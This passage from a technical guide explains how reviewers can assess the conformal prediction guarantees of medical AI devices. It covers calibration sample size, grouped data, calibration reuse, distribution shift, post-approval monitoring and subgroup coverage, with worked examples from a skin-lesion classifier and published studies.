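Kladny and colleagues also accept that their argument does not generally apply to PAC prediction sets, Learn then Test or risk-controlling prediction sets, which have a confidence level built in. With these methods, a maker still needs at least 29 patients to promise 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. With fewer, the device has to list all seven diagnoses for everyone. This is a real improvement for a regulator, because a doctor would notice a device that lists everything but could not notice that coverage is 80%.

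Another response is to use scarce data more efficiently. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) warn that a user who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% when the calibration set is small. They use the older "full" conformal method, in which every labelled case helps both to fit the classifier and to set the threshold. To reduce the computation, they first discard unlikely labels with a faster conformal step, then refit only a lightweight classifier for the remaining labels. Coverage varied less than with the split method, but the full method still formally guarantees only marginal coverage.

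### What extra confidence costs the skin-lesion device

To be 95% confident of covering at least 90% of patients, the maker of the skin-lesion device must use the 462nd score instead of the usual 451st. No lower rank is enough, because the binomial formula above gives only 94.5% confidence for the 461st. Zwart (2026) calls this way of choosing a rank the Small-Sample Beta Correction in *Conformal Tradeoffs*.

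The extra confidence comes with longer lists of diagnoses. Suppose the 451st score is 0.90 and the 462nd is 0.94. Under the first threshold, a diagnosis enters the list if the model's number for it is at least 0.10, and under the second if it is at least 0.06. For one patient, the model assigns 0.62 to mole, 0.19 to benign keratosis, 0.08 to melanoma and less than 0.05 to everything else. The second threshold adds melanoma to the two diagnoses already on the list. For another patient, it might add a harmless condition that the doctor then has to rule out unnecessarily.

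The formula doesn't give the average increase in list length, which depends on the model. The longer lists add the correct diagnosis for about 2 patients in 100 and only wrong diagnoses for others. A reviewer should ask for the average list length and the share of patients who get a single diagnosis at both thresholds.

With a larger calibration set, the maker needs a smaller safety margin. With 1,000 patients, it could use the 916th score, for an average coverage of 91.5%. With 250, it would need the 234th, for an average of 93.2%.

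### How many patients are enough

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) uses the same rule of thumb and puts the probability that coverage falls in that range at about 96%.

Marques calculates how many calibration cases a maker needs for coverage to fall within a chosen margin of the target. For a 95% probability of falling within the margin of a 90% target, the maker needs 128 cases if the margin is five percentage points, 3,448 if it is one point and 13,821 if it is half a point. By this standard, the 500 patients used to calibrate the skin-lesion device are enough to support a claim of "about 90%" if the regulator would accept true coverage of 88%, but too few if approval depends on the difference between 89%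 and 90%.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that coverage measured on a finite test set varies more than the Beta distribution implies, because the test patients are also a sample. For a device calibrated on 500 patients and tested on another 500, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for true coverage. A test result of 88% would therefore not show that the maker had made a mistake, but a result of 82% would need an explanation.

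### Photographs and frames are not independent patients

In all these calculations, n is the number of independent cases. The maker of the skin-lesion device used one photograph per patient, but another maker might take four photographs of each of 125 patients and report n = 500. If the model misjudges one photograph of a lesion, it will probably misjudge the other three.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) explain in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* why pooling cases from different groups undermines the usual proof. Cases from one group resemble each other more than they resemble a case from a new group, so reordering the pooled cases changes their joint probability. This violates exchangeability, so the marginal guarantee no longer follows from the theorem.

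Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, measures how much grouping widens the spread of coverage. For groups of equal size m, the effective sample size is approximately

n_eff = n / [1 + (m−1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation, within a group, between falling on one side of the threshold or the other. If photographs of one patient always fall on the same side, ρ is 1 and the 500 photographs are worth 125. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 200.

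Noonan shows that a maker can get the effective size badly wrong by estimating it from the correlation between the scores themselves. In one constructed example, the scores have zero correlation, yet grouping raises the variance of coverage by 44%. The effective size also changes with the coverage target. When Noonan tested a published language model that finds names in text, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were worth about 485 independent sentences at a 90% target and 621 at 95%.

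Correlation reduces the effective sample size most for video. Suppose a vehicle maker records 100 drives of 1,000 frames each, and the correlation ρ between frames from the same drive is 0.2 at the chosen threshold. The 100,000 frames then provide about as much information as 500 independent frames. Recording twice as many drives would double that number, but recording twice as many frames per drive would barely change it.

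When groups differ in size, m should be the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of cases, which gives large groups more weight than the plain average does. In one of Noonan's simulations, using the plain average understated the standard deviation of coverage by 29%.

The formula is an approximation for a large number of groups. Noonan warns that putting n_eff into the exact formulas for independent cases does not automatically produce a valid guarantee. A worst-case bound allows any dependence within groups, but for 125 patients with four photographs each it gives no finite threshold at 90% coverage and 95% confidence. The simplest remedy is to pick one photograph per patient at random, which gives the maker 125 independent cases and an exact guarantee. The maker can then use the 119th score, with an average coverage of 94.4%, though the lists are longer.

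Patients are also grouped by hospital. If the maker intends to sell only to the three hospitals that supplied the data, and their mix of patients stays the same, the grouping does not matter. If it wants to promise coverage at a new hospital, the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals. Lee and colleagues' method for this case gives each hospital in the calibration set equal weight and reserves one more equal share for the new hospital. With three hospitals, the reserved share is a quarter, which exceeds the permitted 10% of misses, so the threshold is infinite. The maker would need at least nine hospitals to guarantee 90% coverage at a new one with this method, however many patients each hospital contributed.

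Applicants sometimes try to settle the matter by pooling their calibration and test cases, splitting them at random many times and reporting the average coverage. Noonan cites the published results for a system called PASC, which had a coverage target of 95%. Coverage averaged 95.0% over 200 random splits but was 90.6% on the original test set. Random splitting makes the new calibration and test sets exchangeable by construction, so it checks the maker's arithmetic but not how the maker collected the original data. Noonan adds that the gap between the two PASC figures does not prove that grouping was the cause.

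### When the maker uses the calibration set twice

The guarantee also assumes that the maker fixed everything except the threshold before looking at the calibration scores. Suppose the maker instead calibrates 20 candidate models on the same 500 patients and ships the one with the shortest lists. Its lists may be short because the model is good, or because it happened to suit these 500 patients. If chance played a part, its threshold will be too low for other patients.

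In *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) used 500 held-out cases from a protein dataset both to choose among 400 models and to calibrate the winner. Coverage was 88.1% against a target of 90%. In simulations with 200 models and only 50 cases, it fell to about 80%. With 400 models and 500 cases, coverage could in theory be lower than 88.1%, because a bound they quote from earlier work guarantees only about 80.5%.

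Other experiments found less damage. *SpeedCP* (2025) compared tuning two settings on the full calibration set with tuning them on a separate half, and found similar coverage and set sizes. The harm seems to depend on how many options the maker tried relative to the number of cases, so trying two settings on 1,000 patients is much less worrying than trying 400 models on 50.

Good results on one dataset do not restore the guarantee, however. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) examines systems with several stages, where each stage passes on only some of the cases. A simple example would be a device that rejects blurred photographs and then diagnoses the rest. Reusing 1,200 calibration cases at every stage caused no detectable failure on well-behaved data, though the theory did not cover this reuse. The paper then constructs data with opposing scores to show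 that the missing guarantee matters.

If a maker plans for 95% coverage, finds the lists too long and settles for 90%, the standard guarantee no longer applies, as *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out. A reviewer should ask when the maker chose 90% and what else it tried.

The cleanest solution is to tune on one group of patients and calibrate on another. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) uses this separation so that the ordinary proof applies unchanged. In the protein experiment, splitting the 500 cases in half brought coverage back to 90.2%, with prediction intervals about 6% wider than those from the uncorrected method. Liang and colleagues also offer a correction that treats the choice of model as part of the conformal procedure, so it needs no split. It gave 89.9% coverage with intervals about 5% wider.

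For the skin-lesion device, a split would leave 250 patients for calibration. With the ordinary threshold, the coverage that the maker could claim with 95% confidence would fall from 87.7% to just under 87%. This small reduction is worth accepting for a claim that a reviewer can verify. A maker who has already used all 500 patients to choose a model can still correct the problem by calibrating the chosen model on new patients.

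## Checking that the calibration data match the conditions of use

A larger calibration set brings a device's coverage closer to 90%, but only for patients like those in the set. The theorem assumes that next year's patients are exchangeable with the 500 calibration patients. Whether this is true depends on the hospitals, cameras and people involved, so the applicant has to support the assumption with evidence.

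### How the match fails

| What differs in use | Example for the skin-lesion device | What to ask the applicant for |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or equipment | A new camera changes colour and sharpness | Coverage at sites and on cameras that supplied no calibration data |
| Disease prevalence | A cancer clinic sees more melanoma than a family doctor does | The share of each diagnosis in the calibration set and in expected use |
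| Season and weather | A summer tan lowers the contrast around a mole (for a vehicle's camera, fog or snow) | Dates and conditions of data collection |
| Selective labelling | Pathology results exist only for lesions that a doctor chose to remove | How the maker labelled lesions that nobody removed, or why it left them out |
| Uncertain reference labels | The doctors who supplied the "true" diagnoses sometimes err | Who set each label, and how often they disagreed |
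| Software updates | A phone update processes photographs differently, or the maker retrains the model | A new calibration or coverage check after each change |
| Changed behaviour | Doctors who trust the device start photographing lesions they used to ignore | A comparison of patients before and after launch |

A change in prevalence alone can lower coverage. Suppose the device covers 60% of melanomas and 93.3% of everything else. If one patient in ten has melanoma, overall coverage is 90%. At a cancer clinic where three in ten have it, coverage is 83.3%, even though the device and the appearance of each disease are unchanged.

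Wrong reference labels weaken the claim even when the patients are exchangeable, because the guarantee applies to the diagnosis the maker recorded. If 5% of recorded diagnoses are wrong, the list could contain the correct diagnosis for as few as 85% of patients.

The available inputs also vary between sites. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict death in intensive care, using records from 82 hospitals. One patient's record can include a full laboratory panel while another's has only vital signs, and how often each measurement is missing depends on the hospital. The paper also points out that replacing the model requires fresh calibration because the new model produces new scores.

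Changes in behaviour are harder to correct because the device itself causes them. The usual corrections assume the new population is fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers feedback covariate shift, in which the new inputs depend on the data the system has already learned from.

### The kidney-disease study

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example of the effects of a mismatch. The study used a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, of whom 62.5% had chronic kidney disease. Eniolade trained five common types of classifier on 279 of these patients, used 60 to set conformal thresholds for 90% coverage, and tested on the remaining 61. Eniolade then applied the same models and thresholds to 97 patients from a hospital in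 Boston, of whom 23.7% had the disease.

| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Boston patients given one label | Boston patients given an empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 96.7% | 22.7% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
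| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

A prediction set with one label can look like a confident answer and still be wrong. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient a single label, and three quarters of those labels were wrong. The size of a set depends on the model's outputs and a threshold fixed in Vellore, and neither shows whether the new patients resemble the patients used to set it. Yet one of the eight criteria in Eniolade's own readiness checklist rewarded models that gave a single label to at least 70% of the external patients. Four of the five models passed it, including logistic regression. XGBoost failed because more than half of its sets were empty, but a doctor would have noticed an empty set more easily than a wrong label.

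Logistic regression's 23.7% coverage equals the share of Boston patients with kidney disease. A model that predicted the disease for all 97 patients would have the same coverage.

The data from the two hospitals differed in several ways besides prevalence. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. Some inputs that both hospitals recorded may not match either. The Vellore data contain blood urea and the Boston data contain blood urea nitrogen, which is less than half as large for the same patient, and Eniolade describes no conversion. The definition of disease also differed, because the Boston definition was based on estimated kidney function during one hospital stay.

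The models' near-perfect results in Vellore may have made the collapse worse. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) explains that when a model is almost always right and certain, the calibration scores cluster near zero, which puts the threshold near zero too. If the threshold is 0.02, a label enters the set only if the model gives it a number of at least 0.98, so a slight loss of confidence can exclude the right answer. In the paper's experiments, harmless changes to the data reduced coverage by up to 53 percentage points. A reviewer should look closely at a file that reports perfect accuracy and a tiny threshold.

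Eniolade calls the Boston comparison a stress test and warns against reading it as an estimate of clinical performance. The 97 patients come from a demonstration dataset meant for testing software. Still, chance cannot explain the result. Only 23 of the 97 sets were correct, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 33%, far below 90%. Eniolade attributes the 80.3% coverage for logistic regression in Vellore to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the coverage guarantee does not depend on those. With only about 60 patients each for calibration and testing, chance is a plausible cause.

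### Moving models between intensive care units

A more realistic study found smaller losses of coverage. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) transferred models between pairs of American hospitals, using a database of 73,718 intensive care patients. The three tasks were predicting death, identifying which of eight conditions a patient had, and predicting the remaining length of stay. The target was 90% coverage at the receiving hospital. Ordinary conformal sets missed it in 63%, 78% and 60% of evaluations respectively, by up to 30 percentage points.

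About half of such evaluations would fall slightly short of 90% even without any shift, so the size of the worst shortfalls is stronger evidence of a problem than the 63% figure.

Tuwani and Beam also tried a weighted version of the method, described below, which missed the 90% coverage target in only 5%, 27% and 10% of evaluations. However, it produced larger sets. For predicting death, the average size rose from 1.31 to 1.64 labels out of two, so at least 64% of patients got both "survives" and "dies". The average interval for length of stay widened from about 8 days to 34. The low failure rates also suggest that the weighted sets were larger than 90% coverage required.

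### Repairs and what each one assumes

**Weighting the calibration cases.** *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each diagnosis, given the input, does not. The method weights each calibration score in proportion to how common that kind of input is in the new population, divided by how common it was in the old one. The threshold is then a quantile of the weighted scores, with the new patient's own weight replacing the "+1".

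Suppose 400 of the 500 calibration patients are under 60, and a new clinic's patients are half under 60 and half older. The younger patients get weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The cost is a smaller effective sample, for which Tibshirani and colleagues give the rule of thumb

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In this example, the 500 patients count as 320. In the paper's test on measurements of aircraft wing noise, coverage without weighting fell from 90.2% to 82.2% when the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighting brought it back to 90.8%, but the researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

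An applicant has to estimate the weights, usually from unlabelled data at the new site, and errors in that estimate make the result less reliable. The new inputs must also fall within the range of the calibration inputs, because no weight can make up for a kind of patient who is absent from the calibration set. Tuwani and Beam found that a classifier could usually tell which of two hospitals a patient came from, ranking a random patient from one above a random patient from the other 94% of the time. With so little overlap between hospitals, a few calibration patients may receive most of the total weight.

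A similar correction handles changed prevalence. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the weights by how common each diagnosis is in the two populations. This assumes that each disease looks the same in both. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that either correction's assumption suits medicine. During an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, but mutations or partly effective vaccines may also change its symptoms. A new camera creates the same problem for the skin-lesion device, because the same colours in a photograph may now indicate a different lesion.

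**Bounding the loss.** Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask how much coverage a violation can cost. Their bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV( R(Z), R(Zⁱ) )

Here w̃ᵢ is calibration patient i's share of the total weight, R(Z) is the list of everyone's scores, and R(Zⁱ) is the same list after patient i and the new patient swap places. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent patients with equal weights, the loss in coverage is at most about twice the average distance between a calibration patient's distribution and the new patient's. If that average is 0.03, the device keeps at least 84% coverage, but if it is 0.5, the bound is below zero and gives no useful guarantee.

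The bound makes no assumption about the data, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the distances. Barber and colleagues say it is useful only where there is prior reason to expect them to be small. The bound justifies giving older cases less weight when conditions drift. The maker must fix the weights in advance, for instance by multiplying by 0.99 for each step back in time, which makes 500 patients equivalent to about 200 by the formula above. If nothing has drifted, the coverage guarantee still holds in full. An applicant who cites this theorem should state the distance they assume and explain where the figure comes from.

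A maker can prepare for a stated amount of shift between the calibration data and the conditions of use. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs prediction sets that keep their coverage for every population within a chosen distance of the calibration population. If the distance is total variation, a shift of at most 0.05 can lower coverage by at most five percentage points, so a maker who needs 90% coverage aims for 95% and uses the 476th smallest of the 500 scores instead of the 451st. A regulator can discuss this claim because the amount of shift is written down. The weak point is the choice of 0.05. The paper shows how to estimate the likely size of future shifts from data, but a maker with three hospitals has very few past differences to learn from.

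**Adjusting the threshold in use.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the device correct itself. After each case, it updates its working miscoverage level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss makes the next sets larger, and a success makes them slightly smaller. The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including one that an opponent chooses:

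| average miss rate over T cases − α | ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

With the paper's step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the miss rate can differ from its target by at most 181/T after T patients with known diagnoses. This limit is 36 percentage points after 500 patients and falls to one point only after 18,100.

This guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time. If every month were equally busy, a device that covered 95% of patients for ten months and 65% for the other two would meet a 90% target for the year. A device that listed all seven diagnoses for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth would also meet it. In Gibbs and Candès's tests on stock prices, the method did much better than these examples, keeping coverage over two-year windows close to target through the 2008 financial crisis. That is good evidence for forecasting, where the true outcome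 is known each day. It is weaker evidence for skin diagnosis, because biopsy results take longer and most patients never have a biopsy.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) found in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that guaranteeing an average miss rate very close to the target makes coverage fluctuate more than necessary from one case to the next, even if the population never changes. Over T independent cases, even a perfectly calibrated device's average miss rate typically strays from the target by an amount proportional to 1/√T. An algorithm that must keep the average closer than this has to make later prediction sets too large after bad luck and too small after good luck. Looser guarantees avoid this extra fluctuation.

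### What the applicant can test before approval

The most direct test is to measure coverage at hospitals that contributed no data to training or calibration. The results should be reported separately for each hospital. If coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of equal size, the pooled figure exactly matches a 90% target. A study by You and colleagues shows that this kind of cancellation can mislead researchers about whether a method works. They calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. For one model, this reduced the larger of the two groups' errors by 1.9 percentage points when they pooled the hospitals, but by less than half a point when they evaluated each hospital separately and averaged the results.

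Without labels, an applicant can compare inputs between sites by using a classifier to tell the sites apart, as Tuwani and Beam did. If the classifier separates them easily, the populations differ, though coverage may still hold. With labels, the applicant can compare the nonconformity scores. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, did this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. On the tasks where coverage failed worst, the distance was between 0.68 and 0.96.

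Some methods estimate performance at a new site from unlabelled data alone. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* proposes one and tests it on mammography, dermatology and tissue images. Such estimates can help a manufacturer decide where to look for problems. They can't replace labelled cases, because a method that uses only images can't detect a change in the diagnoses that go with them if the images themselves stay the same.

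Passing any of these tests does not prove exchangeability. Suppose a new hospital checks 100 patients and reports a problem only if the miss rate is significantly above 10% at the usual 5% level, which takes at least 16 misses. If the true coverage there is 85%, the device still has a 57% chance of passing. Requiring the applicant to show that the miss rate is acceptably low is better. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 15%, the device may miss no more than 8 of 100 patients. A device with true coverage of 90% would manage that only about a third of the time, so an applicant with such a device has a reason to test more patients. Even a large test covers only the hospitals and months sampled, so it cannot show whether coverage will hold after a later change, such as a camera update.

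### What monitoring can detect after approval

Repeating an ordinary test every month is a poor way to monitor a device, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. With independent monthly tests at the 5% level, a device exactly at the permitted miss rate has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. Sequential methods avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

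Conformal test martingales do so by betting against exchangeability. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the procedure:

1. **Rank.** When a new patient's diagnosis becomes known, the monitor computes the share p of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, breaking ties at random. If the patients are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
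2. **Bet.** The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each new value of p, it may bet that p will be low, which multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. Under exchangeability this factor averages 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit.
3. **Raise an alarm.** If the money ever reaches c, the monitor reports a shift. The probability that this ever happens to exchangeable data is at most 1/c.

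With c = 20, the chance of ever setting off a false alarm is at most 5%. Eight patients in a row with p = 0.02 would multiply the money by 1.48⁸, or about 23, and set off the alarm.

This alarm means only that something has changed, and the change may be harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and begins to treat more young adults, whose risk is lower and easier to predict. An ordinary martingale may then raise an alarm even though the predictions are no worse. The method Prinster and colleagues propose reweights the scores to adapt to mild changes in the patient mix. It is designed to raise an alarm when the mix changes too much for reweighting to handle, or when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

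A regulator usually cares more about the miss rate, which Podkopaev and Ramdas track directly. Their monitor computes an upper confidence bound on the original miss rate and a lower bound on the miss rate in use that stays valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. They tested it on an image classifier whose prediction sets were built to miss at most 10% of true labels, with a tolerance of five percentage points. When they added artificial fog to the images at three levels of severity, only the heaviest fog consistently did enough harm to raise the alarm.

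The method accepts labels that arrive late or in batches. Late labels postpone true alarms without causing extra false ones. When labels are scarce, the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the missing ones, then corrects the resulting error rate with a small number of true labels. The correction works however bad the guesses are, provided the labelled patients come from the same population as the rest. Zhang and colleagues note that monitoring without any labels, as in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), requires assumptions that are hard to validate.

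### A monitoring plan for the skin-lesion device

Suppose the maker claims 90% coverage and agrees with the regulator that a miss rate above 15% is unacceptable. Each month the maker picks 100 patients at random, before the device has displayed anything, and pays for a full diagnosis of each, whatever the device then lists. The diagnoses take two months to arrive. Picking the patients in advance prevents the selective labelling described earlier. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors a question-answering system in a similar way, allows some cases to go unlabelled as long as the cases to be labelled are also picked in advance.

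The alarm rule is a bet that the miss rate is 20% rather than 15%:

- The balance starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 0.20/0.15, or 4/3, and each covered patient multiplies it by 0.80/0.85, or 16/17.
- If the balance is below 1 at the end of a month, the maker resets it to 1.
- If the balance at the end of a month is 100 or more, the maker raises an alarm.

At a miss rate of 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 4/3 + 0.85 × 16/17 = 1, and at lower rates it is less than 1. So if the true miss rate never exceeds 15%, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 months.

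Now suppose a phone update at the start of month 5 raises the true miss rate from 10% to 22%.

| Month | Misses among 100 patients | Month's multiplier | Balance before any reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 21 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 23 | 7.0 | 24.5 |
| 7 | 22 | 5.0 | 121.6 |

The data from month 7 trigger the alarm, but diagnoses take two months to arrive, so the alarm comes at the end of month 9. If 2,000 patients a month use the device, 10,000 will have used it since the update by then, and about 1,200 more patients than expected will have received a list that omits the right diagnosis. A reviewer can ask for this calculation before approval and decide whether the delay is acceptable. Labelling more patients each month would reduce the months of data needed to detect the problem, but the diagnoses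 would still take two months to arrive.

Without the resets, four good months would have reduced the balance to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value, and it would then have taken about eight bad months to reach even an alarm level of 20. Averages since launch are also slow to reflect a decline that follows a long good period. When conditions drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tracks the average miss rate over the whole period of use. If this device had run for four years at a 10% miss rate before the update, that average would pass 15% only after another 35 months at 22%.

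A lack of alarms from the monitor is weak evidence that the miss rate is within the agreed limit. The balance tends to grow only if more than about 17% of patients have a miss, so a steady rate of 16% would break the limit and might go unnoticed for years. The maker could bet on a smaller difference, but the monitor would then react more slowly to large ones.

The plan should also state what happens after an alarm. Doctors could stop relying on the lists while the maker recalibrates. By the time of the alarm, the maker will have selected 200 patients in months 8 and 9 whose diagnoses are still pending and so played no part in it. Once those diagnoses arrive, the maker can use them to set a new threshold, if the regulator has approved such a change. The new threshold would restore average coverage of 90% for patients photographed with the updated phones. But with only 200 patients to calibrate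 on, the coverage that the maker could claim with 95% confidence would fall from 87.7% to 86.4%.

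## Checking coverage for subgroups and hard cases

The monitoring plan above tracks one miss rate for all patients, so it would not reveal a group whose diagnoses the device has often missed from the start. Suppose one patient in ten has dark skin, and the device covers 55% of these patients and 93.9% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 93.9% = 90%. The maker's claim is true, yet nearly half of the patients with dark skin get a list that omits their diagnosis.

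Something similar happens with real photographs. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained five networks to sort skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They calibrated each network on 500 images and repeated the calibration ten times. Coverage met the target overall, but it was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common diagnosis, and below it for melanoma and the other five diagnoses.

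### Why no maker can promise 90% to every patient

A regulator might respond by asking for 90% coverage for each individual:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every photograph x, whatever the distribution

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that when inputs vary continuously, only uninformative prediction sets can guarantee coverage at every individual input without assumptions about the data distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for numerical predictions, where the average length of the interval must be infinite.

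The skin-lesion device illustrates the reasoning. The guarantee assumes nothing about how diagnoses vary between similar photographs. For any patient's photograph, it must therefore also hold in an imaginary population that differs from the real one only in that every lesion within a tiny neighbourhood of that photograph is a vascular lesion. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the 500 calibration patients will almost certainly include nobody from it. The maker would then have the same data in both populations, and the device would display the same list. In the imaginary population, that list must include "vascular lesion" at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for the other six diagnoses, so the list must contain, on average, at least 6.3 of the seven.

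The result does not apply if a maker assumes that similar photographs have similar diagnoses. Coverage for individuals can then approach 90% as the data grow, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free and holds only in the limit of infinite data.

Barber and colleagues also examine a weaker demand, 90% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to meet it is to miss only 1% of all patients, because even if every miss falls in the same tenth, that group's miss rate is 10%. For the skin-lesion device, this means using the 496th of the 500 scores as the threshold instead of the 451st. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better, so a useful guarantee has to be limited to specified groups.

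### Calibrating by group or by diagnosis

If the groups do not overlap, the maker can sort the calibration patients by group, compute a threshold for each group, and use the threshold for a new patient's group when making a prediction for that patient. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The usual proof applies within each group, so each group has its own marginal guarantee.

Calibrating separately for each diagnosis gives the label-conditional guarantee defined earlier. Because the new patient's diagnosis is unknown, the device tests each possible diagnosis against the threshold for that diagnosis.

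However, each threshold then depends on fewer patients. Suppose 25 of the 500 calibration patients have the darkest skin type. Their threshold is the 24th smallest of their 25 scores. By the Beta calculation described earlier, coverage for this group averages 92.3% but ranges from 82.4% to 98.6% across the middle 90% of devices, a much wider spread than with all 500 patients. Coverage has a 27% chance of being below 90% and a 9% chance of being below 85%.

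Dividing calibration patients by both skin type and diagnosis leaves few in each group. Six skin types and seven diagnoses make 42 combinations, with an average of 12 patients each. If a combination has fewer than nine, its diagnosis appears on every list for that skin type. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a maker with enough data to calibrate every combination might do better using it to improve the classifier. That may be better for accuracy, but nobody can check coverage for a group without labelled patients from it.

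A maker needs less data if it clusters diagnoses with similar scores and sets one threshold per cluster. The guarantee then applies to each cluster as a whole, so if melanoma shares a cluster with ordinary moles, the maker can no longer promise anything about melanoma alone.

Groups may also overlap, as with women, people over 70 and people with dark skin. Giving a patient who belongs to all three the largest of the three thresholds preserves the guarantee for each group. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, warn that this kind of approach can be very conservative. They describe two alternatives that still require someone to list the groups but build the threshold from one adjustment per group. The version by Christopher Jung and colleagues gives a PAC-style guarantee, and the one by Isaac Gibbs and colleagues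 guarantees coverage for every listed group at any sample size.

### Hard cases

Some groups with poor coverage are not defined by demographics. Kaur and colleagues sorted test images by the model's confidence and by how highly it ranked the true label. When the model's first choice was wrong, coverage fell as its confidence rose, because a more confident model produces a shorter list of possible labels, which is less likely to include the true one.

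A device can't have a separate threshold for cases where the model is wrong, because nobody knows which those are at the time of use. Kaur and colleagues instead use a trust score, which is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image with a different label from the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest one with the predicted label. A low score suggests the prediction is doubtful. They calibrated the thresholds using both the model's confidence and the trust score, and coverage across skin types improved on a set of clinical photographs, although the method had no information about skin type.

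A reviewer can also ask for coverage by length of list. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah, 2026) tested a common conformal method on 17,778 scans, each showing one of 11 organs. Coverage was 93.2% against a target of 90%, but only ten scans got more than one label, and six of those ten lists included the right organ. Ten cases are too few to measure coverage well (the exact 95% interval is 26% to 88%). The larger problem is that about 1,200 other scans got a single, wrong label. With a different setting, 1,244 scans got more than one label, and coverage was at least 94% in every band of list length that occurred.

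Octadion and colleagues write that their method ensures a 90% probability for "every patient", but they acknowledge in their discussion that distribution-free guarantees of this sort are impossible. A reviewer should strike an "every patient" claim like this from a submission.

### The Alzheimer's audit

The most detailed audit of subgroup coverage is *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examines forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. It used data from 400 participants in ADNI and 658 in OASIS-3, two American research cohorts. Two models used data from a single visit to predict brain and cognitive measurements one, two and four years later. A later visit counted as covered only if every measurement fell within its predicted range.

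The audit examined nine attributes, including age, sex, race, education, diagnosis, severity of dementia and copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers named the highest-risk group for each attribute before looking at coverage, except for sex, where neither group was the obvious choice. Across two cohorts, two models and two coverage targets, there were 68 combinations to check.

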